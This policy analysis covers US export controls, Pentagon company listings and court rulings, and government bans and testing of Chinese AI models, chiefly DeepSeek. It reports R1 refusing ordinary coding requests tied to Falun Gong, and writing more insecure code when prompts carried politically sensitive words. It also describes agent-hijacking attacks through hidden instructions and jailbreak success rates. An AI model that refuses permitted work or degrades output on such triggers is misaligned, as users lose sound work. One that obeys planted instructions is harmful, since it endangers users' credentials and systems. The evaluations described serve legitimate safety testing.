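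The ten companies included drone makers, defence contractors, and two firms, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, that are trying to reduce American dependence on Chinese minerals. China's ministry said it was protecting national security and responding to Washington's "wrongful act." The second explanation suggests that the companies were not chosen only for their own conduct.

### How the courts have reviewed the Pentagon's listings

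Within ten weeks of the June list, judges ruled at least partly in favour of three listed companies. None of the three develops general-purpose AI models, but the same statute covers Alibaba and Baidu.

WuXi AppTec won the most immediate relief. On August 7, Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia stopped the Pentagon from enforcing the company's designation while the case continued. In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), he compared the label to a scarlet letter that warns others to keep away. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) reports that he found factual defects in all three of the Pentagon's reasons. The ruling casts some doubt on how carefully officials prepared the June list, but it does not show whether their evidence against Alibaba or Baidu is any better.

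On August 14, the court decided DJI's appeal, which centred on secret evidence. The Pentagon had given DJI a report but blacked out everything except the heading in the section on how the company contributed to China's defence industry. A lower court still upheld the finding that DJI contributed to that industry, using facts from elsewhere in the report and arguments from the government's lawyers. Garcia reversed that part of the ruling because judges may uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave. He sent the case back so that the lower court could read the secret section.

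But Garcia accepted the Pentagon's inference that DJI received state help through its status as a technology centre. DJI had complained that the Pentagon did not list Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell, which it said had the same status and made products with military uses. The court answered that the Pentagon does not have to investigate every comparable company before listing one. If DJI had its facts right, the Pentagon can count a Chinese government award against a Chinese company and ignore the same award when a German carmaker holds it. Hesai's lawyer raised a related worry that the government's reading of the statute could cover almost any technology company operating in China, even an American one.

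The Hesai decision came four days later and went further on procedure. The Pentagon first listed Hesai in January 2024. After the company sued, the Pentagon removed it from the list in October and put it back the same day on partly new grounds, without first showing Hesai the evidence. Hesai argued that this violated the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to deprive persons, including corporations, of liberty or property without due process of law.

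Besides damage to its reputation, the company must show that it lost a legal right or that the stigma has largely shut it out of its trade. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), the judge relied on a 1971 Supreme Court case about a police chief who posted notices in liquor shops forbidding sales to a named woman. The notices disgraced her and took away a right that her neighbours had. Hesai's listing similarly attached a damaging label to the company and disqualified it from government contracts. Hesai did not have to name a contract that it had lost.

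DJI had lost on this constitutional point because its lawyers argued only that the stigma had shut it out of its trade, which was hard for a market leader to show. The two results do not mean that DJI deserved less notice than Hesai.

The Pentagon argued that a company with advance notice could hide its ownership or move assets into new entities. Garcia accepted that a specific danger of this kind might justify acting before giving notice, but found that the Pentagon had not explained why it applied to Hesai, a publicly traded company that already knew it was under scrutiny. The Pentagon also said that Hesai had identified no evidence that would have changed the outcome, but the court refused to assume that a reply would have made no difference. A later summary judgment order about a different Pentagon label, applied to Anthropic, cites the decision.

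### What notice and reasons a foreign company is owed

A company facing the Pentagon's list now has considerably more protection than one facing Commerce's.

| | Entity List | 1260H list |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before listing | None required | Required, unless the Pentagon shows a specific need to act first |
| Published reasons | Often a sentence for a whole group of companies | A justification for each company, under the 2024 amendments |
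| Access to evidence | None required before listing | The unclassified material, before the decision is final |
| Chance to reply | A request for removal after listing | A reply before the decision is final |
| Review in court | Largely limited to constitutional claims | Judges can examine the evidence and the reasoning, and can read classified material privately |

These rights have limits. The court left Hesai's 2024 designation in place while the Pentagon corrected its procedure, and by then the Pentagon had already listed the company again. DJI's entry on the June 2026 list cites affiliations with several Chinese government bodies and a "Single Champion" award, but gives little detail about those connections.

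The Hesai ruling did not address the Entity List, though Hesai's lawyer told Todd that it could affect similar government lists. The Entity List is closer to the liquor-shop notice in one respect, because it restricts sales to a named buyer. But a company in DeepSeek's position might have trouble relying on the ruling. In a 1999 case about an Iranian opposition group, the same appeals court held that a foreign organisation with no property or presence in the United States has no rights under the due process clause. The 1260H list covers only companies that operate in the United States in some way, while Commerce can put a company on the Entity List even if it has never had an American office.

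## US limits on chips, cloud computing and model outputs for Chinese-owned companies

DeepSeek is not on the Entity List, but other US export rules apply to every Chinese developer, listed or not. Since November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the chips are going to a branch abroad. Such a company could still rent the same chips in someone else's data centre outside China, for example in Malaysia. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the Commerce Department had decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that export rules did not cover providing computing power over a network.

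A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closes much of that gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export control office, issued the rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to BIS (2026). A Council on Foreign Relations fellow quoted in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) had never before seen BIS issue a rule it did not write. The rule is "interim final", so companies must obey it while BIS collects comments, which are due by January 19, 2027.

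### What triggers a licence

The nationality test in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers computing power for any company headquartered in Macau or a "Country Group D:5" country, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Group D:5 lists countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. The test has no ownership threshold and does not depend on a company's military ties or past conduct. Data centres and chip exporters must still investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from those countries.

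Under the rule, a data centre's operator or supplier needs a licence only if the centre gives such companies access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance," or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working with. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer and faster B200s.

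TPP measures maximum computing speed, while training compute is the total number of operations performed, so slower hardware can still train a large model if it runs for longer. At 40 percent of their top speed, a reasonable rate for a large training run, 760 H100s would take about four months to perform the 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations behind DeepSeek's V3, and about two and a half years to perform the 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations in the earlier example of the Hangzhou and San Francisco companies. A Chinese developer can therefore still rent enough computing power abroad to train a respectable model without anyone needing a licence, but not enough to keep up with the leading developers.

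The rule counts chips in "linked data centres" together, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by renting 700 chips in each of several linked sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. Chips in unlinked sites would be hard to use for one large training run, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. It is less clear how the threshold applies to two unrelated Chinese customers in the same building, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on how the rule adds up computing power.

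The chip supplier or the data centre's owner or operator applies for the licence, not the Chinese customer. Before the chips reach the data centre, the company exporting or transferring them must apply if it has "knowledge" of how the centre will use them. Under export law, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking. If a data centre already has the chips and later starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator may have to apply. Operators that were serving such companies before the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions."

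BIS reviews these applications case by case, which is formally more lenient than the presumption of denial that many companies on the Entity List face.

### A Singapore subsidiary renting chips in Malaysia

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou owns a subsidiary in Singapore, and the subsidiary rents 1,000 H100s from a Malaysian data centre operator. The subsidiary has a Singapore address and Singaporean directors, and it isn't on any American list. It still counts as Chinese under the November rule because its ultimate parent is in Hangzhou. The 1,000 chips have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million, above the threshold. If the rental began before the rule was published, the Malaysian operator must get a licence by February 17 to continue it.

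The result changes with the number of chips, what the customer does with them and where its parent is.

| Customer and chips in Malaysia | Aggregate TPP | Does serving this customer require a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou developer's Singapore subsidiary, 700 H100s | 11.1 million | No |
| Same subsidiary, 1,000 H100s | 15.8 million | Yes |
| Same subsidiary, 500 H100s in each of two linked data centres | 15.8 million | Yes |
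| Same subsidiary, 1,000 H100s recommending products to online shoppers | 15.8 million | No, because commercial recommendation systems are exempt |
| San Francisco developer's Singapore subsidiary, 1,000 H100s | 15.8 million | No |

US limits could still affect the American subsidiary somewhat. Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) thinks buyers there are more likely than usual to divert them. Chips for companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt, but according to Stan the exemption depends on monthly reports. A supplier therefore needs a licence to send new chips to a Malaysian operator, even one whose customers are all American, but not to an American operator in Malaysia.

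If the Hangzhou developer's subsidiary bought the chips instead of renting them, the 12 million threshold would not help it, because the 2023 licence requirement has no such threshold. Some exporters seem to have overlooked this. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for chip exports worldwide, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Quartz (2026) reports that the announcement created a loophole, which Chinese companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia may have used to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, without the required licences. On May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) issued guidance that its decision not to enforce the rule had never covered companies with a Chinese parent. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* traces the licence requirement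 for these companies to November 2023.

### Gaps in the headquarters test

BIS justifies the rule by the harm advanced models could do, including through weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. But a supplier doesn't have to find out what a customer is training, except to apply the exemption for recommendation systems. A Chinese hospital group that uses 1,000 H100s to train a model to read X-rays needs a licensed supplier, while an American company training a model to find software flaws does not. BIS judges each application separately, so it could grant the licence for the hospital group, and its decisions will determine how much a model's use matters in practice.

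The test can also miss companies that another agency would call Chinese. If several Chinese citizens personally own a developer and run it from Singapore, Treasury's investment rule treats it as Chinese. The November rule applies to companies with a headquarters or parent company in China, and this developer seems to have neither.

The rule also depends on location. It controls exports and transfers abroad, so it does not cover a chip that stays in the United States. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. One argument for allowing this is that American officials could inspect or shut down such a centre much more easily than one in Malaysia. But if the danger lies in what a Chinese developer trains, keeping the chips in the United States does not reduce it. Nanos, Patel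 and Sherman, who work at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expect Congress to pursue further legislation.

### The 50 percent affiliates rule

The Entity List normally covers only the companies it names, so a listed company's subsidiary could often buy American goods that its parent could not, provided it didn't pass them on. On September 30, 2025, BIS published a rule that automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned, in total, by listed companies. If Zhipu and another listed company each held a quarter of a robotics startup, the startup would have become restricted, even if the two owners were unrelated and BIS didn't know the startup existed. Suppliers also had to treat a listed company's significant minority stake as a warning sign.

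This ownership test applies only when the owner is on a list, so it does not cover every Chinese company. When it applies, it covers everything the Entity List restricts, which is much more than chips.

The affiliates rule was in force for about six weeks. In October 2025 Beijing announced wide controls on exports of rare earth minerals. Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed to a truce, and on November 10 the Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the rule for a year. The suspension was later extended to January 10, 2027. *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (DIGITIMES, 2026) describes the extension as part of the truce.

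Beijing extended the suspension of its April 2025 ban on dual-use exports to 16 American organisations for the same two months as its relief for companies on the unreliable entity list, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Chinese exporters must still apply for a licence to supply the 16 organisations.

BIS released the remote-access rule a week after the extension began. As of December 2026, an unlisted Singapore subsidiary of Zhipu can therefore buy ordinary American equipment for its own use, even though its parent is on the Entity List, but a Malaysian company needs a licence to rent that subsidiary 1,000 H100s. It is reasonable to argue that chips should come first, since laboratory equipment adds little to a language model. However, the two governments now bargain over the affiliates rule. If BIS was right in 2025 that unlisted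 subsidiaries were undermining the Entity List, they can still do so while the suspension lasts.

### Distillation and who commits it

A developer that is short of chips can save computation by training its model on the answers of someone else's, a method called distillation. For example, it might open accounts with Anthropic, send the company's model a very large number of programming questions, and train its own model to produce similar answers. The developer never obtains the original model's parameters, but its own model gains some of the same skills at much lower cost. American companies routinely use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own large models.

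Anthropic objects to rivals doing this without permission. In February 2026, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so customers there have to disguise their location to use it.

In an April 2026 White House memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He said the government would share information with American developers and look for ways to hold the foreign organisations accountable. A bill from the House Foreign Affairs Committee would create a process for identifying foreign companies that extract the abilities of closed American models and punishing them with measures such as sanctions.

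Unlike the chip rules, the memo and the bill are about an act, copying American models. The bill would not affect a Chinese developer that has never copied one, but it might affect a German company that has. In both, the company doing the copying must also be foreign.

If a San Francisco startup opened the same fraudulent accounts, Anthropic could close them and sue for breach of contract, since its terms forbid customers from using its models' outputs to build competing models. Prosecutors might consider fraud charges if the startup had lied to get access. A copyright claim would be weaker, because US courts require a human author and a model wrote the outputs. The government could not put an American startup on the Entity List.

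Part of this difference is easy to defend, because sanctions may be the only penalty that would hurt a company in Hangzhou with no American assets. A California court can make a local startup pay damages but has little power over such a company. That is an argument for treating any foreign company beyond the reach of American courts differently, whether it is Chinese or French. It doesn't explain why copying a model would be a national security matter when a Chinese company does it and a contract dispute when an American startup does. To justify that, officials must also argue that the Chinese state could use the copied abilities. They may also worry that a copied model will lack the original's safeguards, but a copy made in San Francisco could lack them too.

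By November 2026, American developers' own defences were among the measures that affected Chinese companies most. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic, together with the chip rules, were delaying new models at Z.ai (Zhipu) and DeepSeek. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes pressure from both the government and American rivals. The American developers have a commercial reason to stop distillation whatever its effect on security, because it helps competitors sell similar abilities for less.

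### How far behind Chinese models are

If the controls work, Chinese models should lag behind American ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable model, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. He used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI, a research group, looked only at cybersecurity and found a longer lag in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

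The two estimates are compatible because Raschka's is based on general benchmarks and Epoch AI's on one difficult skill, and a developer can be closer to the leaders on some tasks than on others. Epoch AI's figure is more useful for officials worried about hacking. Neither estimate includes the stronger models that leading American developers keep for internal use, so the gap between the best American and Chinese models could be larger.

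Both also compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is different from comparing China with the United States. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the closed leaders and roughly three months behind Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model.

The lag also doesn't show what caused it. Without any controls, Chinese developers might still have trailed by three months, or they might have been level. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was, which suggests that the controls held it back. If Chinese developers also gained some of their models' capabilities by distilling American models, the lag understates how much the shortage of chips held them back.

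### Early evidence on the November rule

Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers foreign providers, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). The gap between Chinese models and their competitors could be as much as nine months, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026).

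Moonshot's estimate comes from unnamed sources and describes a complete loss of access. The rule doesn't cut off all access, since Moonshot can rent below the threshold and its suppliers can apply for licences. If BIS refuses nearly all the applications, the estimate will be roughly right for a company that needs many thousands of chips.

The rule's effect on Z.ai is harder to judge. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026, but Faisal reports that the launch could now slip into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai was still training the model when BIS issued the rule in mid-November, so something else must have caused much of the original delay, though the rule can explain a further one.

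Data centre operators reacted within days. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had put related loans on hold. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the firm's research, puts the value of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule at $12.58 billion. This is good evidence that the rule changed suppliers' behaviour, but it will take longer to learn whether Chinese developers find other suppliers.

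Many companies have found ways around earlier controls. SemiAnalysis estimates that enough Nvidia chips to draw more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China despite the restrictions. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that much power would run roughly a million of them.

Trade statistics provide part of the evidence. Taiwan records server exports by the country they are shipped to, while China records imports by the country where they were made. A server made in Taiwan and shipped to China through Malaysia therefore counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China.

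Legal trade could account for much of that gap, because the category includes ordinary servers that need no licence. SemiAnalysis argues that the prices point to AI chips, since servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server. The inference is plausible, but outsiders can't check the whole estimate because the firm sells its more detailed data to subscribers.

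### Do controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Critics argue that the controls will eventually stop working because they help Huawei. Chinese developers that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, which gives it the money and demanding customers it needs to improve its chips. Once those chips are good enough, the critics say, US controls will no longer hold back Chinese developers, and Huawei will be able to compete with Nvidia in other countries. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which had billions of dollars in sales at stake, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to about half.

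Some evidence supports his view. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with an advanced processor made in China, which many American officials had thought the controls would prevent. In September 2025 Huawei published a three-year plan for new AI chips, and by then Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying some of Nvidia's products. In January 2026, a year after Commerce put it on the Entity List, Zhipu released an image model that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei chips.

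However, an image model is much easier to train than a leading language model. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's for training. Moonshot's preference for foreign computing and the smuggling of restricted American chips also suggest that Chinese chips are worse. Chinese companies would be unlikely to pay middlemen for American chips if they could get equally good ones at home. A small gap between Chinese and American models is weak evidence of self-reliance, since Chinese developers may have narrowed it partly with American chips.

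The Chinese government also wanted a domestic chip industry before it needed one, and set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, eight years before the first broad US controls on AI chips. The controls have probably made Chinese companies more willing to buy from that industry, but nobody can say by how many years they have sped up its development. The November rule is also meant to slow the industry's growth, by making it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made in factories abroad.

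The United States has both tightened and loosened its limits. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications to sell China certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. This change fits the argument for keeping Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) cap shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States, and require the buyer to block unauthorised remote users. Shipping an H200 to Shanghai and renting one in Malaysia to a Shanghai company can now both require a licence, and BIS can approve either.

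## DeepSeek: government bans and what testing found

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and a week later its free chatbot was the most downloaded app in Apple's US App Store. Within days, several governments that had no control over which chips the company bought banned the app from official devices.

DeepSeek's app and website send whatever a user types to the company's servers in China. Its models are also open-weight, so anyone can download a copy and run it without sending DeepSeek any data. Most of the bans began as a response to the app, while most of the published tests examined downloaded models.

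### Data law and nationality

| Government or regulator | Date | Measure | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's data protection authority | January 2025 | Ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data | Privacy law |
| Taiwan's digital ministry | January 2025 | Barred government agencies from using it | A Chinese product that could leak information |
| Texas | January 2025 | Banned it from state devices | Fear of Chinese government access |
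| Australia | February 2025 | Banned it from federal systems and devices | Advice from security agencies |
| South Korean ministries | February 2025 | Blocked it on government computers | Data collection and possible leaks |
| South Korea's privacy regulator | February 2025 | Had DeepSeek suspend new downloads | Privacy law |

New York and Virginia followed Texas in February, and the US Navy had already told its members not to use DeepSeek.

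Privacy regulators in Italy and South Korea acted under laws that apply to any company. The Italian authority rejected DeepSeek's claims that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. In 2023, the same authority stopped OpenAI from processing Italians' data through ChatGPT. It lifted the block about four weeks later, after OpenAI changed its privacy notices and controls. South Korea's regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a company in the ByteDance group without proper consent. DeepSeek stopped the transfers, and its app returned to South Korean app stores in April 2025.

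A company can end a ban imposed under data law by changing what it does. It can't do that in Texas, where the governor banned several Chinese apps at once, objecting to the Chinese Communist Party's reach into them. Australia's ban is harder to classify. The minister responsible called the approach "country-agnostic", and the ban named one company's products rather than a country's. But a security agency that worries about what Beijing could demand from DeepSeek is partly worrying about the company's nationality.

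### The American federal bans

Congress first named DeepSeek in a law in the defence act for fiscal 2026, which took effect in December 2025. Section 1532 bars the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek, from High Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind it, and from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The Pentagon had 30 days to remove the banned systems, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project that tracks AI laws. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) says the Secretary of Defense can waive the ban case by case for purposes such as research, evaluation or counterterrorism. It also says section 6604 gives similar instructions to the Director of National Intelligence.

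The act also binds contractors when they work on defence or intelligence contracts. The law firm Freshfields says the act mainly targets one corporate family, but that its full definition of "covered AI" requires contractors to check a model's origins and its developer's ownership. This is harder when a small software supplier doesn't advertise which model its product runs on than when the product carries the DeepSeek name.

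The No Adversarial AI Act, the June 2025 procurement bill, would extend this approach to every federal agency. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency group that assesses risks in government technology purchases, would have 60 days to list "any artificial intelligence that is produced or developed by a foreign adversary" (U.S. Senate, *No Adversarial AI Act*, 2025). The White House budget office would publish the list within 180 days, and the council would update it at least every 180 days after that. An agency that used one of the bill's exceptions would have to give written notice (Digital Policy Alert, *No Adversarial AI Act (HR 4142) was introduced to House of Representatives*).

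An owner could get its AI off the list by certifying that no foreign adversary had produced or developed it, and the council would review the claim, according to CongressDocket's *To protect the United States Government from foreign adversary AI*. A developer in Hangzhou could not certify this even if it fixed every weakness in its model. A badly secured model from an American or French company would never have been listed.

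The bill has not passed. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House China committee, offered its text as an amendment to the fiscal 2026 defence bill, but Congress enacted the narrower section 1532. In October 2026 the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, still described what his bill would do "if passed" (House Select Committee on China, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026).

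The order Moolenaar welcomed came from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and used a 2018 law to achieve much of the bill's purpose, at least for DeepSeek. After a recommendation from the same council, DHS told civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) quotes the official notice, which extends the order to "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations." Agencies can ask for exceptions, and the order does not cover their national security systems. The order is dated July 24, 2026, but the government did not publish it until October 20.

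DHS cited data going to servers in China, possible malware and the general risk to federal systems as reasons for the ban (Johnson, *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). The administration barred DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies but held back its addition to the Entity List, perhaps because a procurement ban harms China much less than an export restriction would.

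The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) was still a bill on December 8, 2026, the date on its text. Earlier drafts included provisions on AI procurement and adversaries' AI capabilities, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Until Congress passes a new act, section 1532 remains the main defence statute on DeepSeek.

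### The House committee's allegations

Much of the political case against DeepSeek comes from an April 2025 report by the House China committee. The committee alleged that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to the Chinese Communist Party, slants its answers to suit the party, copied American models and used restricted Nvidia chips. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

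The best-supported claim is that user data goes to China, because DeepSeek's privacy policy said it stored data there. The committee also said the data passed through infrastructure connected to a company the US government had designated as a Chinese military company, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. That company was China Mobile, a state-owned telephone operator. Security researchers had found code in DeepSeek's web login page that could connect to China Mobile's systems. They saw no data go there when they tested logins from North America, but they could not rule it out for other users. So there was evidence of storage in China and of a technical link to China Mobile, but the claim that the party received the data was inferred from the state's legal power to demand it.

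The committee also had evidence of censorship, but newspapers overstated the scope of the main figure. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that DeepSeek alters or suppresses up to 85 percent of its responses. The figure matches a January 2025 test in which Promptfoo, an American software company, asked R1 only about politically sensitive subjects such as Taiwan. The rate would be lower for everyday questions, such as requests for recipes.

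The committee inferred that DeepSeek had copied, and the two parties worded the claim differently. The majority's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (House Select Committee on China, 2025), stated as fact that DeepSeek had trained its model on unlawfully obtained material. The minority's version, *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025), hedged the claim, and HSToday reports that the finding itself was worded as "highly likely." American developers made more detailed distillation allegations the following year.

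*US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* (Huot-Marchand, 2025) reports that the chip allegation also led the committee to open an inquiry into Nvidia. DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which American rules allowed Nvidia to sell to China until October 2023. A violation would therefore have to involve other chips or later purchases.

The committee also thought the American lead over China was probably about three months, not the 18 months people often cited. Government testers have since measured a lead of more than three months.

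### The first government tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a Commerce Department office that tests AI models. In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some private so that developers could not have trained on the questions.

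The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The largest gaps were in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that GPT-5-mini also cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar results.

The security results are more relevant to the bans. In an attack that security researchers call agent hijacking, someone hides instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as an email telling it to forward the user's passwords to a stranger. CAISI simulated such attacks and found that agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the malicious instructions than agents running on leading American models. Some hijacked agents sent phishing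 emails or downloaded and ran malware.

A jailbreak is an attack by the user, who words a request so that the model ignores its safeguards. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8 percent. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

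Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the evaluation showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." The differences CAISI measured are too large to dismiss, but they don't support a conclusion about foreign AI. The weak models all came from DeepSeek, and CAISI did not test a second Chinese developer or a French or Canadian model. The results therefore can't show whether DeepSeek's models did worse because the company is Chinese or because it put less work into safeguards than OpenAI and Anthropic did.

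### Whether other Chinese models have the same faults

CAISI later tested models from other Chinese developers, and censorship was the most consistent fault across them. In December 2025 CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing developer Moonshot, agreed with about 26 percent of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese, roughly the same as R1-0528. The figure fell to 7 percent in English, and the model showed little censorship in Spanish and Arabic. Chinese regulations require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so one would expect models from companies under the same law to share this tendency.

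Vulnerability to hijacking varies more between models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against Zhipu's newest model. Against an automated system that keeps searching for better attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not as long as closed American ones. On this measure, Zhipu, which is on the Entity List, had a safer model than DeepSeek, which is not.

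GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI asked it, without stating a malicious purpose, to build working attacks on known flaws in the Chrome browser's code. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models.

CAISI tested the safeguards of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as the public receives them, including any filters the companies run around the model to block dangerous requests. It tested the Chinese models without added filters, because someone who downloads them would get them that way. This comparison is realistic about what an attacker could use, but it is less fair as a comparison of countries, since some of the gap comes from comparing a closed service with a model that has no added filters.

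The gap in ability has also moved. In May 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American leaders. DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks had suggested about two. CAISI's method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

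On CAISI's published scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260, giving GPT-5.5 roughly 14 times the odds. If V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a problem, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time. The earlier finding on price did not hold for V4 Pro, which was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks.

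Hacking ability has risen fastest. When British and American testers examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, it scored 32.2 percent on building exploits, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 steps on average. GLM-5.2 completed 11 and the leading American models 28.5, TechInformed reports.

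Five months later, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at hacking new simulated networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, so the result fits Epoch AI's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag. Anyone can download Kimi, whereas Anthropic restricts who can use Mythos.

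### Political words and insecure code

In November 2025 the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike published a study of security flaws in code written by DeepSeek's R1 model. Its researchers gave R1 about 30,000 coding requests based on 50 tasks, adding details that should not affect the code, such as who the customer was or where the system would run. Serious security flaws appeared in 19 percent of the programs when the request contained no politically sensitive words, and in 27.2 percent when it said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

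R1 also refused about 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while the Western models in the study almost always wrote it. In some cases R1 planned a full answer in its reasoning and then declined to give it.

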